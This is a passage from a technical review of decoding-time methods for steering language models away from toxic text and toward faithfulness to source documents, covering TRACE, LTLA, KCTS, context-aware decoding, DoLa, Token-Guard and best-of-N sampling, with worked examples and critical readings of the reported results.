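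The neighbourhood also depends on which draft the program samples. If 30% of the continuations after a token are insults, the draft is probably polite, and so are most sentences that differ from it by a few words. SConE gets more information from a sample, but its result still depends partly on chance. The experiments used two independent sampling runs for each prefix, which reduces this dependence slightly.

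In a test on Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, with 400 prompts and ten continuations per prompt, SConE cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 37.25% to 0.25%. Best-of-N cut it to 2.75%. The same classifier guided generation and scored the outputs, so some of the improvement may come from exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

### An exact sum in a simpler model

TRACE, by Weng and colleagues, avoids sampling noise by computing the future satisfaction probability exactly for a simpler model that imitates the base model.

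The simpler model is a hidden Markov model. At each step, it moves randomly to one of a fixed number of hidden states, then generates a token with probabilities that depend on that state. Once the current state is known, earlier tokens don't help predict what comes next. A program can therefore store one value for each combination of state and number of remaining tokens, and reuse these values for every prefix.

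Weng and colleagues generated ten million texts with GPT-2 Large and fitted a model with 4,096 states to those texts. They need to do this only once for each base model, whatever the constraint.

The constraint also has to take a form that the sum can handle, which is why TRACE's classifier only multiplies one weight w, between 0 and 1, for each token:

score of the text = w(x₁) × w(x₂) × … × w(xₙ)

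Ten tokens with a weight of 0.99 each and one with a weight of 0.05 multiply to a score of 0.045, so a single bad token is enough to give the whole text a low score.

To learn the weights for non-toxicity, Weng and colleagues used Perspective to score GPT-2's continuations of the training prompts. They then minimised the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual scores. This loss penalises missed toxicity most. For a predicted non-toxicity of 0.5, the loss is 2.59 if the actual score is 0.1, but only 0.35 if the actual score is 0.9.

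They also sharpened the labels before training, by multiplying the log-odds of non-toxicity by 10 and adding 3. A non-toxicity of 0.2 becomes about 0.00002, and 0.5 becomes 0.95. This makes the labels nearly binary, with the boundary at a toxicity of about 0.57. Since Perspective was used both to label the training data and to score the experiments, TRACE may benefit from the circularity that Hartmann and colleagues warn about.

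### A two-state example

Suppose the hidden Markov model has only two states, calm and heated. It never writes an insult in the calm state, and 40% of its words are insults in the heated state. Insults have a weight of 0 and all other words have a weight of 1, so the average weight of a word, e, is 1 in the calm state and 0.6 in the heated state. The model stays in the calm state with a probability of 0.9 and moves from the heated state to the calm state with a probability of 0.5.

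The backward part of the calculation needs no prefix. Let B(k, z) be the probability that the next k words contain no insult, starting from state z. With no words left, it is 1 for both states. Otherwise,

B(k, z) = Σ p(z′ | z) × e(z′) × B(k − 1, z′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states z′. With one word left, the calm state gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. For two words, the program multiplies each term by the value for one word, which gives 0.9 × 1 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.912.

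| Words still to come | From calm | From heated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.912 | 0.72 |

The forward part tracks which state the model is probably in. Suppose the probability of the calm state is 0.75 after "My boss is". For the next word, it becomes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80. If "such" has a probability of 2% in the calm state and 12% in the heated state, choosing it would lower the probability of calm from 0.80 to 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.024) = 0.40. If "often" has a probability of 6% in the calm state and 1% in the heated state, choosing it instead would raise the probability of calm from 0.80 to 0.96.

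With two more words to come, the satisfaction scores are:

- "such": 0.40 × 0.912 + 0.60 × 0.72 = 0.80
- "often": 0.96 × 0.912 + 0.04 × 0.72 = 0.90

TRACE multiplies the base model's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 by these scores and rescales, which lowers the probability of "such" from 0.60 to 0.57. If the true values for the base model were 0.5 and 0.9, exact reweighting would have lowered it to 0.45. The calculation has no sampling error, but two states can't represent how strongly "such" predicts an insult.

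In the full method, each score also includes the weights of the words already written. These weights are the same for every candidate and cancel out, which leaves the candidate's own weight. The program computes the backward table once per constraint. During decoding it needs only the forward update, which adds about 10% to the running time.

### How much the simpler model contributes

The tests used the standard protocol, with 10,000 non-toxic prompts for GPT-2 Large and 1,000 for Gemma 2B, a small Google model. In the rows marked "sharpened", the program also multiplies the log-odds of the satisfaction score during decoding.

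| Base model | Control | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | none | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | TRACE | 0.187 | 0.026 | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | TRACE, sharpened | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 2B | none | 0.359 | 0.23 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 2B | TRACE, 1 million samples | 0.195 | 0.03 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 2B | TRACE, 10 million samples | 0.189 | 0.02 | 17.7 |

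Sharpening acts as a control weight applied to the odds. With a multiplier of 1.8, the highest value Weng and colleagues tried, scores of 0.9 and 0.99 become 0.981 and 0.9997, so the decoder almost stops distinguishing between two safe tokens. Scores of 0.1 and 0.2 become about 0.02 and 0.08, which doubles the ratio between two dangerous tokens. DExperts and the subtracted score from Tu and colleagues have the opposite effect on safe tokens.

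These results are surprisingly good for such a crude classifier. Weng and colleagues found that its cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error) against Perspective's scores was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. Because it only multiplies word weights, it can't reliably distinguish "he is an idiot" from "nobody thinks he is an idiot". TRACE scores individual texts inaccurately, but it covers every continuation the hidden Markov model allows and counts each according to its probability.

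Giving each word a fixed weight can be a good compromise for reducing toxicity, because many toxic continuations contain a word that is offensive almost anywhere, and the difficulty is predicting that it will appear. It would be a poor way to improve faithfulness, because whether "1931" is right depends on the document and the rest of the sentence, which a fixed weight can't take into account.

TRACE's reported lead over GeDi and FUDGE is weak evidence about this trade-off, because Weng and colleagues copied those two methods' scores from older papers in which plain GPT-2 had an average maximum toxicity of 0.527 rather than 0.385.

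Their experiment on Gemma is more informative because it changes only the hidden Markov model. They conclude that the model's quality has a significant effect, but the effect in the table is small. Training it on ten times as many samples lowered average maximum toxicity by a further 0.006, after the smaller set had lowered it by 0.164. Perplexity rose slightly. The toxicity probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02 are rounded, and with 1,000 prompts a gap of 0.01 is about 1.4 standard errors if the runs are independent.

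Each candidate's score includes its own word weight, which works like a softer and much longer list of banned words. Some of the fall in toxicity probably comes from this weight alone, but Weng and colleagues don't report a run without any lookahead, so the amount is unknown.

A clearer advantage is that a new constraint needs only a new set of weights, which took at most ten seconds to fit. The program can also combine constraints by multiplying their satisfaction scores. On 7,500 prompts, steering GPT-2 towards text that was both non-toxic and political gave a toxicity probability of 0.027, about the same as steering for non-toxicity alone. A separate classifier's average score for political content rose from 0.17 to 0.34. Weng and colleagues also fitted weights for 76 fictional and historical characters, using about 300 question-and-answer pairs for each. They graded these imitations with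 the same classifiers that had steered them, which makes the high scores hard to interpret.

### Setting the hidden state with the base model

*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations*, a November 2025 preprint revised in February 2026, proves that a hidden Markov model with *n* states can pass on at most log₂ *n* bits of information about the prefix. For 4,096 states, the limit is 12 bits. Identifying one token in GPT-2's vocabulary can take more than 15 bits.

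In practice, an ordinary hidden Markov model doesn't make good use of even this much. In the paper's example, "they fired the coach after just one", replacing "coach" with "employee" should make "season" and "game" much less likely as the next word, but it hardly changes the model's predictions.

The paper's method, Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), lets the base model choose the hidden state:

q(continuation | prefix) = Σ p(z | prefix, from the base model) × q(continuation | z)

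A single added layer turns the base model's representation of the prefix, a vector of 1,280 numbers, into probabilities for the 4,096 states. The layer and the hidden Markov model are trained together to maximize the probability of the base model's actual continuations, while the base model stays fixed. The 12-bit limit still applies, but the method can make better use of those bits.

Running the base model again for every candidate token would be slow, so LTLA runs it once on the prefix and then takes one forward step in the hidden Markov model for each candidate, as in the two-state example. The backward table remains valid because the transition and token probabilities are the same for every prefix. Predicting a new hidden Markov model for each prefix might be more accurate, but it would require recomputing the table at every step.

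LTLA predicts continuations better than an ordinary hidden Markov model. Perplexity fell by 10 to 15% overall and by 60% for the next token. The benefit shrinks for tokens further ahead, because the base model sets only the starting state and the simpler model makes the predictions from there.

The effect on detoxification was much smaller. On GPT-2 Large, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.163 with the ordinary hidden Markov model to 0.152, and toxicity probability fell from 0.016 to 0.015, while perplexity stayed at 29.8. The second measure is labelled average toxicity in the main results table but a probability in the full table in the appendix. The 0.001 change in toxicity probability is less than one standard error if both runs used the usual 10,000 prompts.

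The fall from 0.163 to 0.152 may be real, but it could have causes other than the better starting state. The figures for the ordinary model are identical to those for TRACE with sharpening, so they probably come from the earlier experiment. TRACE was trained on texts that GPT-2 generated without a prompt, while LTLA was trained on continuations of RealToxicityPrompts, which resemble the test. Different versions of Perspective may also have scored the two sets of outputs. Training both models on the same texts and scoring their outputs on the same day would show whether the better starting state reduces toxicity.

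The same idea works with images, because the base model's vector can represent a picture as well as words. In a test on hateful memes, LTLA steered the captions of Qwen2-VL, a small Alibaba model, and average maximum toxicity fell from 0.249 to 0.188. The table seems to swap the labels for this measure and toxicity probability. As labelled, about a quarter of the images would have a caption that scores above 0.5, which is impossible if the average maximum is only 0.087. The setup also describes a prompt that asks for non-toxic captions, and that prompt alone lowered toxicity to 0.224. If the LTLA run used it too, decoding control accounts for only 0.036 of the drop.

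Most detoxification tests stop after 20 tokens. LTLA was also tested on continuations of 1,000 tokens, looking 128 tokens ahead at each step. Toxicity probability fell from 0.226 to 0.006 and average maximum toxicity from 0.369 to 0.156, with almost no change in perplexity or diversity. Plain GPT-2 scored slightly lower here than on short texts, although a longer text has more chances to include an insult, possibly because a single insult counts for less when Perspective scores a thousand tokens together. If so, some low-scoring long texts could still contain insults.

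## Decoding methods that keep answers to their evidence

Faithfulness is harder to steer than toxicity because the satisfaction score must depend on the source document as well as the text so far. Errors also tend to come late in the sentence. For example, "The bridge opened in" is consistent with any document about the bridge, and the sentence becomes faithful or unfaithful only with the next token.

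A decoder that intervenes only at the unsupported token can act too late. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) includes an excerpt from an obituary of an Irish actor and a model's summary of it. The summary ends with "aged 82", but the excerpt gives no age. Once the model had written "aged", any number would have been unsupported. To prevent the error, a decoder would have had to avoid "aged", even though the word would be fine in a summary of an article that gave the age.

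### Tree search with a detector of unsupported text

*KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) trains a detector to judge whether a passage supports an unfinished response, then uses it to guide a search. FUDGE and NADO, the earlier methods with trained predictors, give every prefix the label of the whole text, so if a response goes wrong at its fifteenth word, its first five words still count as unsupported. Choi and colleagues consider these labels noisy. Their detector, RIPA, learns from labels that are 1 until the first unsupported token and 0 from there on.

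Human annotators rarely produce labels this detailed, so Choi and colleagues create them artificially in two ways. They pair a response with an unrelated passage and label every token 0. They also cut a response at a random point, have a language model finish it at a high temperature so that it is more likely to make things up, and label only the added tokens 0.

They describe RIPA's output as an estimate of future support, but the labelling rule concerns the text so far. Under this rule, "aged" in the obituary summary would count as supported and "82" would not. The search therefore has to do most of the looking ahead. For each token of the response, the program repeats four steps:

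1. It starts from the current text and follows a branch of possible next tokens. At each fork it takes the token with the highest value of: average detector score + c × base probability × √(visits to the fork) / (1 + visits to the token). The second term sends the search to probable tokens that it has seldom tried, and c sets how strongly.
2. At the end of the branch, it adds the base model's most probable next tokens.
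3. It scores the text on that branch with the detector, without completing it.
4. It updates the average score of every token on the branch.

After a fixed number of rounds, the program writes the token that it visited most often and starts again from there.

The main test used Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker draws on Wikipedia passages. The base model was Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with three billion parameters, and it always received the right passage. An automatic evaluator scored responses for naturalness and groundedness, meaning how well the passage supports the response. The last column measures how closely the response copies the passage, character by character.

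| Decoding | Detector's labels | Groundedness | Naturalness | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | no detector | 75.7 | 71.7 | 37.1 |
| Reweighting (FUDGE) | whole text | 83.5 | 73.7 | 54.0 |
| Tree search | whole text | 83.9 | 74.5 | 54.2 |
| Reweighting | RIPA | 87.9 | 70.3 | 56.6 |
| Tree search (KCTS) | RIPA | 91.8 | 62.3 | 51.9 |

Replacing reweighting with tree search raised groundedness by 3.9 points with RIPA, but by only 0.4 points with the older labels. Searching more branches helps little if the detector can't distinguish good ones from bad ones.

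Three people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, also rated 100 responses for groundedness on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 1.95 for nucleus sampling, 2.19 for FUDGE, 2.37 for KCTS and 2.62 for ChatGPT. A model can raise its groundedness simply by copying, but KCTS still scored higher than sampling when Choi and colleagues left out the copied responses (2.24 against 1.81). The raters also found KCTS more fluent than sampling, although the automatic naturalness score had fallen by nine points.

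Choi and colleagues then used the search for only the first few tokens and let the base model generate the rest by ordinary sampling. Controlling five tokens raised groundedness to 85.9, nearly two thirds of the full gain. The opening of a response seems to determine much of what follows. This would fit with words like "aged" committing the model to supplying facts it doesn't have.

### Completing a summary before scoring it

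Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, avoid judging unfinished text. For each of the five most probable next tokens, the program writes the rest of the summary greedily, scores the complete summary against the article, and adds the result to the token's score:

log p(summary so far | article) + w × score(completed summary, article)

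The control weight w was 55 for XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, and 25 for CNN/DM, a news set with longer summaries. The score uses a language model's representations to match each word of the summary with the most similar word in the article, then averages the similarities. It is quick to compute but crude, since "1931" and "1932" have similar representations.

Wan and colleagues also applied the same score to the unfinished summary, to test whether the completion matters. They measured errors with DAE, a separate model that checks whether the article supports the relations between words in a summary. With greedy decoding on XSum, DAE found errors in 65.4% of summaries. Scoring unfinished text lowered this to 64.1%, and scoring completed text lowered it to 60.5%. On CNN/DM, the corresponding figures were 8.2%, 8.2% and 5.7%. Part of the difference may come from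 the scorer, because such metrics are designed for whole summaries. A detector trained on prefixes, like RIPA, might have done better on the unfinished ones.

Beam search with this look-ahead did better still. Wan and colleagues compared it with reranking, in which ordinary beam search writes ten summaries and the program keeps the one that scores best on a combination of four faithfulness metrics. Human annotators judged 200 XSum summaries from each method:

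| Decoding | No factual error | Major factual error | DAE error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 32.0% | 55.0% | 76.2% |
| Greedy | 45.0% | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| Beam search | 43.5% | 44.5% | 63.5% |
| Beam search, reranked | 49.5% | 36.5% | 51.5% |
| Beam search with look-ahead | 56.5% | 31.5% | 50.0% |

The DAE column makes reranking look better than it is, because DAE is one of the four metrics used to choose its summaries. When both methods used the same word-matching score, the DAE error rate was 56.3% with reranking and 50.0% with look-ahead. Look-ahead can produce summaries that are not among beam search's ten. In the human ratings, it led plain beam search by 13 points, which is about 2.6 standard errors if the two sets of ratings are independent. It led reranking by seven points, which is only 1.4 standard errors.

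The summaries also departed less from the article's phrasing, by 7% on one measure, but the share without errors rose by 30% in relative terms, so copying probably explains only a small part of the gain. Annotators found the look-ahead summaries the most informative of the five.

On CNN/DM, 98.0% of the beam search summaries already had no errors, which left little room for improvement. XSum is harder partly because of its training data. Wan and colleagues cite earlier work that found unsupported content in more than 70% of its human-written reference summaries. The base model, BART-large, learned from those references to add details that the article lacks. Look-ahead prevented some of these additions, but 43.5% of its summaries still contained an error.

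### Comparing predictions with and without the document

Context-aware decoding needs neither a detector nor a completed text. Shi and colleagues run the base model twice at each step, once with the document in the prompt and once without it, and amplify the difference:

new logits = (1 + α) × logits with the document − α × logits without it

Here α is the control weight. In their example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers "Two" when asked how many there were, partly because its training data is out of date. With invented probabilities, the correction works like this:

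| Answer | Without the document | With it | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Three | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

"Two" is still the most likely answer when the document is included, but "Three" is four times as likely as it was without the document. For α = 1, the decoder multiplies the 0.40 for "Three" by 0.40/0.10 and the 0.50 for "Two" by 0.50/0.80, then rescales.

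By Bayes' rule, the ratio of a token's probability with the document to its probability without it also equals the factor by which the token raises the probability of the document itself. Tu and colleagues estimate the same quantity by placing a passage after the answer and scoring how likely the passage is. Context-aware decoding computes it for every token in the vocabulary from two runs of the model. In effect, the method counts the document 1 + α times, but it doesn't estimate how the sentence will end.

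Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for questions where the document contradicts the model's memory. NQ pairs each question with a document that contains the answer. NQ-Swap replaces that answer in the document with a random name or other entity, and the model scores a point for giving the replacement. The XSum column shows scores from a factual consistency classifier.

| Model and decoding | XSum | NQ | NQ-Swap |
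|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B, ordinary | 47.7 | 23.8 | 9.6 |
| LLaMA 30B, context-aware | 66.4 | 34.0 | 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5 11B, ordinary | 29.8 | 85.5 | 73.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B, context-aware | 35.0 | 82.5 | 77.1 |

LLaMA, which had no instruction training, gained 28 points on NQ-Swap. FLAN-T5, which was instruction-trained and already followed the document most of the time, gained four. FLAN-T5 also lost three points on the unaltered questions, although its training had included that dataset. These 2023 results already suggested that better-trained models would have less to gain.

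### DoLa and the model's own knowledge

DoLa resembles context-aware decoding but uses no document. Its aim is factuality, a distinction that *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) also draws between the two methods. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, start from evidence that a language model's later layers contribute more factual knowledge than its earlier ones. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, and the step that turns the last layer's output into next-token probabilities can also be applied to any earlier layer. At each token, the program:

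1. Computes the next-token probabilities from the last layer and from a set of earlier layers.
2. Picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's.
3. Drops every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability in the last layer.
4. Divides each remaining token's probability in the last layer by its probability in the earlier one, and rescales.

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Seattle" rises from 0.40 in the earlier layer to 0.45 in the last, while that of "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.35. The ratios of last-layer to earlier-layer probability are 1.125 and 7, so with only these two candidates "Olympia" gets a probability of 0.86. The third step is necessary because a very improbable token could have a very large ratio by chance.

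Chuang and colleagues report gains of 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, and "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. For LLaMA-33B, the combined score rose from 31.7 to 49.1, but truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The model declined to answer much less often (8.2% of its answers, down from 38.1%). For LLaMA-7B, truthfulness rose from 30.4% to 42.1%.

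The multiple-choice results are similarly mixed. The share of probability that the models assigned to true answers rose by 13 to 23 points for all four LLaMA sizes. But the share of questions where the right answer ranked first rose by 6.6 points for the smallest model and changed by about a point or less for the others. Chuang and colleagues consider this second measure more prone to fluctuation. On FACTOR, where the model must pick the correct completion of a long paragraph, most gains were between two and four points.

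In one example from the DoLa paper, the question is when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. Ordinary decoding gave 4 July 1776, and DoLa gave the correct date, 2 August. If a user had supplied a document with the July date, DoLa's answer would still have been true but would have been unfaithful to the document.

### Token-Guard

Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, check text at three levels while the model writes it. For each candidate token, the program calculates

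0.6 × similarity to the text so far + 0.4 × base probability

where the similarity compares the model's internal representation of the token with the average of the tokens already accepted. Tokens below 0.4 fail. The program groups consecutive accepted tokens into segments and scores each segment on its tokens' scores (weight 0.5), the smoothness of the transitions between them (0.3) and its similarity to the input (0.2). It accepts segments scoring at least 0.75, discards those below 0.55, and rewrites the weakest token and its neighbours in the rest, up to three times. Finally it assembles segments into complete answers, scores these for factual consistency and coherence, and tries again or returns "cannot answer" if the result is too low.

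These scores are a weak test of faithfulness. Any token with a similarity above 0.67 passes the first check even if its base probability is zero, since 0.6 × 0.67 is already 0.4. A wrong year will usually resemble the surrounding text as closely as the right one. Only a fifth of the segment score depends on a direct comparison with the input.

The reported gains are nonetheless large. The table shows F1 (word overlap with a reference answer) averaged over seven test sets. Guided decoding has the highest F1 of the four competing methods on both models.

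| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 44.3 |
| Guided decoding | 34.7 | 45.8 |
| Token-Guard | 51.0 | 54.0 |

The other three baselines, chain-of-thought, tree-of-thought and predictive decoding, are general methods for improving reasoning. The main comparison omits context-aware decoding, DoLa and KCTS, so it doesn't show that Token-Guard is better than other methods aimed at reducing hallucination.

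Token-Guard also prompts the model to rely on the input and answer in a fixed format. On two of the test sets, removing this prompt lowered average F1 from 56.2 to 43.9, compared with 39.1 for guided decoding. If the competing methods did not use an equivalent prompt, about 12 points of Token-Guard's 17-point advantage over guided decoding could come from prompting. The fixed format could itself raise F1, because extra words lower this word-overlap score even when they are true.

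### Context-aware decoding and DoLa on newer models

The original tests of context-aware decoding measured how often it corrected a wrong answer. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) also measure how often it changes a correct answer to a wrong one. They tested the method and two variants that adjust the control weight at each token, AdaCAD and CoCoA, on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Mistral's Ministral 3 8B.

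In one of their examples, the question is who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model gives the correct answer, Michael Gambon, without the passage, and the passage confirms it. Ordinary decoding with the passage also gives "Michael Gambon", but all three context-aware methods give "Richard Harris", the first actor. This can happen because the formula favors answers whose probability rises when the passage is added. A correct answer that is already near certain has little room to rise, so a small increase in another answer's probability can overtake it. Suppose Gambon's probability is 0.98 without the passage and 0.90 with it, while Harris's rises from 0.005 to 0.08 because the passage refers to the first actor. With α = 1, Gambon's score is 0.90²/0.98, or 0.83, and Harris's is 0.08²/0.005, or 1.28.

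Tao and Agrawal's remedy is to choose at each token between the model's predictions with and without the passage. The decoder uses the prediction without the passage if it is confident and the two nearly agree. Otherwise it uses the prediction with the passage, applying a contrastive formula only if that prediction is uncertain. Averaged over their full benchmarks, this beat plain context-aware decoding by 11 to 27 points and AdaCAD by 4 to 11. The gains over plain context-aware decoding were even larger in their controlled tests, but those tests favour the new method because the model already answers two thirds of the questions correctly and confidently from memory, and ordinary decoding with the passage gets the remaining third right.

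The contrastive formula itself contributed very little. The decoder used it for only 1 to 2% of tokens. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 questions of each type, the results hardly changed without it:

| Passage | Ordinary decoding with the passage | Choice between predictions, no contrast | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer, which the model lacked | 64% | 62% | 62% |
| Contains a substituted answer (NQ-Swap) | 52% | 52% | 51% |
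| Contains a misleading detail | 29% | 31% | 31% |

Just giving this model the passage worked as well as the full method on the first two types, where context-aware decoding is supposed to help. The test covered only one small model and 100 questions per row, but the result agrees with the small gains on FLAN-T5 in 2023.

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also finds that methods that change token probabilities, such as DoLa, offer limited additional benefit on instruction-tuned models, and suggests that alignment training has already captured much of what they offer. Modern instruction-tuned models score 55–83% on TruthfulQA, whereas the benchmark's designers expected models to score 2–33%. The study identifies five evaluation choices that can each change the size or even the direction of a reported improvement.

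Positive results continue to appear, though largely on older models. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the model's attention distribution to choose DoLa's earlier layer, and reports improvements over standard decoding on LLaMA, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. On LLaMA-7B, its best variant puts 62.8% of the probability on true answers and beats DoLa in the same experiment. But Chuang and colleagues reported 63.8% for the original DoLa on that model, so differences in setup may matter as much as the choice of layer.

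*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) concludes that contrastive decoding does not reduce the number of objects hallucinated by models that take images as input. It attributes the benchmark gains to a change in decoding behaviour, and recommends comparing each method with greedy decoding and with a control that alters the output without using the method's supposed mechanism. Such controls would also be useful for text, since DoLa raised LLaMA-33B's score by reducing refusals while truthfulness fell.

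### When the document is wrong or lacks the answer

A decoder that ties an answer more closely to a document also ties it to the document's mistakes. In NQ-Swap, the answers scored as correct are false ones planted in the documents, so LLaMA's improvement from 9.6% to 37.7% means that it repeated planted errors about four times as often. Following the document is right if it is a correction or a private record and wrong if it is an unreliable web page, but the decoding formula is the same in both cases.

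Greater faithfulness makes answers more accurate only if the document is right more often than the model's memory when the two disagree. Suppose they disagree in 100 cases, with the document right in 60 and the model's memory in 25. A method that makes the model follow the document in 90 cases instead of 50 adds 40 × (0.60 − 0.25), or 14 correct answers, if the extra cases are typical. If the document is right in 20 and the model's memory in 55, the same method loses 14. As models learn more facts, disagreements on well-known subjects become more likely to result from errors in the document, but a company's internal files remain a better source than any model's memory.

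A passage can also mislead without containing a false statement. Tao and Agrawal tested models on some questions paired with passages that mention a plausible but wrong answer. One question asks when the United States normalised relations with China, and its passage mentions a major announcement in 1978. Llama 3.1 8B's answer changes from the correct date, 1 January 1979, to "1978" under both ordinary and context-aware decoding. Stronger models still have this problem. Under ordinary decoding, such passages also made GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 miss questions they had otherwise answered correctly.

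Most experiments on faithfulness avoid these conditions. Choi and colleagues always supplied the right passage, and they warn that their method would probably produce misinformation if the source were false. In their main comparison, Tu and colleagues kept only questions whose retrieved passages supported the answer. In summarisation, the article is the whole source, so no search can fail.

If the search misses the answer, no decoding method can recover it from the passages. The decoder may make the failure harder to notice, because the best-supported text is then a fluent restatement of something irrelevant. A useful system would decline to answer. Token-Guard can return "cannot answer", but its scores measure how well the parts of an answer fit the source and one another, not whether the source answers the question.

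## Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N generates N complete answers and keeps the one a verifier scores highest. Because the verifier scores only finished answers, it doesn't need to predict how partial text will continue. The method also doesn't use or change token probabilities, so it works with models available only through an online service.

Verifiers tend to be more reliable on finished text because developers usually train them on it. Rashid and colleagues prove that such training leaves the scores of unfinished text unconstrained. Training on prefixes fixes this but can make scorers less accurate on finished text. Mudgal and colleagues tested how often several scorers gave the higher score to the reply people preferred, using 1,500 pairs of finished replies. A reward model trained on finished replies did so 70.9% of the time, compared with about 63% for two scorers trained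 on prefixes, even though those two also had access to the whole reply. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noisy training data caused the gap.

### How many samples it takes

If a share p of the base model's answers satisfy the constraint, the chance that at least one of N samples does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 5%, a 95% chance requires 59 samples, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

| Share of answers that satisfy the constraint | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one |
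|---|---|
| 97% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Avoiding toxicity usually belongs near the top of this table. Rejection sampling generates answers until one passes. When p is 5%, this takes 20 attempts on average, but about one run in twenty needs more than 59.

The verifier's mistakes matter more when few answers satisfy the constraint. Suppose it passes every good answer and 5% of the bad ones. If 97% of all answers are good, 99.8% of those that pass are good. If only 5% are good, the bad answers that pass make up another 4.75% of the total, so only about 51% of the passing answers are good. Drawing more samples doesn't improve that percentage.

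When the verifier gives a graded score, drawing more samples can make the result worse, because a larger set is more likely to contain an answer that the verifier badly overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes this as a known weakness of best-of-N as N grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, find the same weakness when they measure success by win rate, which compares pairs of answers. They propose a variant that provably removes it.

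### How far the output moves from the base model

Best-of-N changes which texts the system tends to produce, and the KL divergence from the base model measures how much. Rank all the base model's possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary sample is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of N has rank u with density N × uᴺ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

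log N + (N − 1) × average of log u = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step holds because log u averages −1/N for the best of N answers. The formula gives 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats (units of natural logarithms) for N = 10 and 3.09 nats for N = 59.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when every text is so improbable that the N samples are unlikely to include duplicates, but it can be far too high when the model has only a few likely answers, as with "What is the capital of France?" In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs and the verifier scores one higher. With N = 10, the true divergence is about 0.69 nats, half what the formula gives, and it never exceeds log 2 for any N.

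A yes-or-no verifier also keeps the divergence below the bound. If 97% of answers pass and the program picks at random among them, best-of-10 shifts the distribution by only 0.03 nats. Picking the answer with the lowest toxicity score could shift it by up to 1.40 nats, mostly by choosing among harmless answers.

Stopping at the first answer above a threshold has a different balance of costs. If a share w of answers reach the threshold, the formulas in Beirami and colleagues' paper give a divergence of log(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2, where the win rate is the chance of outscoring one ordinary sample. For scores without ties, the comparison with best-of-10 is:

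| Method | Average samples | Divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Threshold that 24.6% of answers reach | 4.1 | 1.40 | 0.88 |
| Threshold that 10% of answers reach | 10 | 2.30 | 0.95 |

Best-of-N wins more often than the threshold at the same divergence, but less often with the same number of samples. Beirami and colleagues reach the same conclusion and leave open how best to combine the two.

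### Best-of-10 against SConE

Ahmed and colleagues tested SConE, which uses drafted continuations to steer each token, on Llama 3.2 1B. In the same test, they ran best-of-N with N = 10, generating 100 texts per prompt to produce ten outputs. Half of the 400 prompts were toxic.

| | Plain sampling | Best-of-10 | SConE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability, all prompts | 37.25% | 2.75% | 0.25% |
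| Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | 64.50% | 4.50% | 0.00% |
| Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | 10.00% | 1.00% | 0.50% |
| Average maximum toxicity | 0.371 | 0.049 | 0.019 |
| Perplexity | 12.18 | 15.46 | 14.88 |

Plain sampling produced toxic text for 149 of the 400 prompts, best-of-10 for 11 and SConE for one. Toxic prompts account for nine of the ten fewer failures with SConE than with best-of-10. On non-toxic prompts, best-of-10 failed twice and SConE once, which is no evidence of a difference. The two methods have similar perplexities, both higher than the 12.18 of plain sampling. The plain samples used different sampling settings, however, so the increase may not come entirely from the control.

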